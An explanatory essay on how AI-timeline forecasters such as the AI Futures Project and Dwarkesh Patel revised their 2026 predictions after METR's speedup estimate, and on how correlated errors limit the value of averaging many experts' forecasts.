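The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times during 2026. At the start of the year, it mainly forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

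The main reason was METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The forecasters had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimates 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would have to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he reduced this to one year.

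In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved its dates only slightly earlier. It also clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts by the same authors had been unclear about whether they allowed for a deliberate slowdown, so the difference between the old and new dates may partly reflect this clarification.

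The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

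When a result differs this much from a model's forecast, either something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or the measurement was wrong. METR itself would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. They then discarded the model's simulated futures that didn't match the new speedup, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the rest was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Anyone who now distrusts the model has reason to give the simpler methods more weight, though most of them still give dates in 2027.

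Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind. The Limitless Podcast had reported that he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, he thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, perhaps only months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027.

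Patel was particularly struck by how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. He also cited evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of AI users among the researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day at the end of August. That increase doesn't prove that research has sped up by the same amount.

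### Why 300 experts can count as three

Both November announcements relied on METR's report, which in turn relied on data from Anthropic, so their shared conclusion doesn't come from two independent investigations. Patel also worked on parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. If METR overestimated the speedup, both forecasts are probably too early for the same reason.

The same problem can affect a whole panel. Suppose that a typical expert's forecast of when AGI will arrive is wrong by 10 years, so the variance of the errors is 100. Suppose also that 30 of this comes from a mistake that all the experts share, such as trusting the same misleading report, and 70 from mistakes that differ from person to person. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then 30/100, or 0.3.

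Averaging 300 forecasts cancels most of the individual errors, reducing their contribution to the variance from 70 to 70/300, or about 0.2. The 30 from shared errors doesn't shrink, so the average has a variance of about 30.2 and is typically wrong by 5.5 years. If all the errors had been independent, averaging just over three forecasts would have been as accurate, because 100 divided by 3.3 is about 30.

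For *n* experts whose errors all have the same variance and the same correlation *r* with one another, the equivalent number of independent experts is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

When *r* is 0.3, adding another 2,700 experts makes almost no difference. But nobody knows the value of *r* for forecasts of AGI dates. To estimate it, researchers would need the same experts' forecasts on many similar questions whose answers are now known.

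A survey of dates can't reveal the shared mistake either. In the example, the standard deviation of the experts' dates would be about 8.4 years (the square root of 70) whether the shared mistake made them all two years too late or 20 years too late. If the experts made almost no individual mistakes, their dates would be nearly identical and could still all be 20 years off.

Shared sources are one reason for correlated errors. AI forecasters read the same few benchmark results and company announcements, and the AI Digest survey gave all its respondents the same outdated revenue figure.

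Forecasters also copy one another, sometimes for good reasons. In August, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's boost to programmers was growing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He chose five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower. Deferring to them may well have improved his forecast, but if all three then agree, his agreement is weaker evidence than if he had ignored them. Copying others for fear of looking foolish, often called herding, also makes a panel's agreement weaker evidence, and it is less likely to improve anyone's forecast.

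People in a group can also make similar errors because of how the group was selected. A newsletter about AI attracts readers who already take rapid progress seriously, so if one of them is too optimistic, the others probably are too. The members of a university department that hires people who doubt language models could all be too pessimistic.

### Why averages are still useful

A defender of expert surveys can reply that averages usually beat individuals, even when the individuals share mistakes. For squared errors, this follows from a simple rule:

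squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose AGI arrives in 2045, and three experts had predicted 2030, 2040 and 2050. Their squared errors are 225, 25 and 25, which average about 92. Their average forecast, 2040, has a squared error of 25. The difference, about 67, is the variance of the three forecasts.

By this measure, the average forecast is never worse than the individual forecasts are on average, because a variance can't be negative. But it can be worse than the best individual forecast. In this example, two of the three experts were exactly as accurate as the average forecast.

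The rule also shows that averaging helps most when experts disagree. If all three had said 2040, the average would have been no better than any one of them. So when experts agree closely, a survey's average is only as good as each expert's own forecast.

Prediction markets, which combine many people's judgements into a price, are also hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting that includes AI systems. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse on market questions than the market price they had been given, so they would have scored better by copying it. None clearly beat it. One of the two that came closest was itself a combined forecast, the median of a group of superforecasters.

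A person with no special knowledge of AI should therefore usually prefer a panel's average to the view of one randomly chosen expert, but this doesn't justify confidence that the average is close to the truth. An organiser who wants a better average should look for people who rely on different evidence before looking for more people. By the formula above, the average of ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is expected to be more accurate than the average of 3,000 whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.
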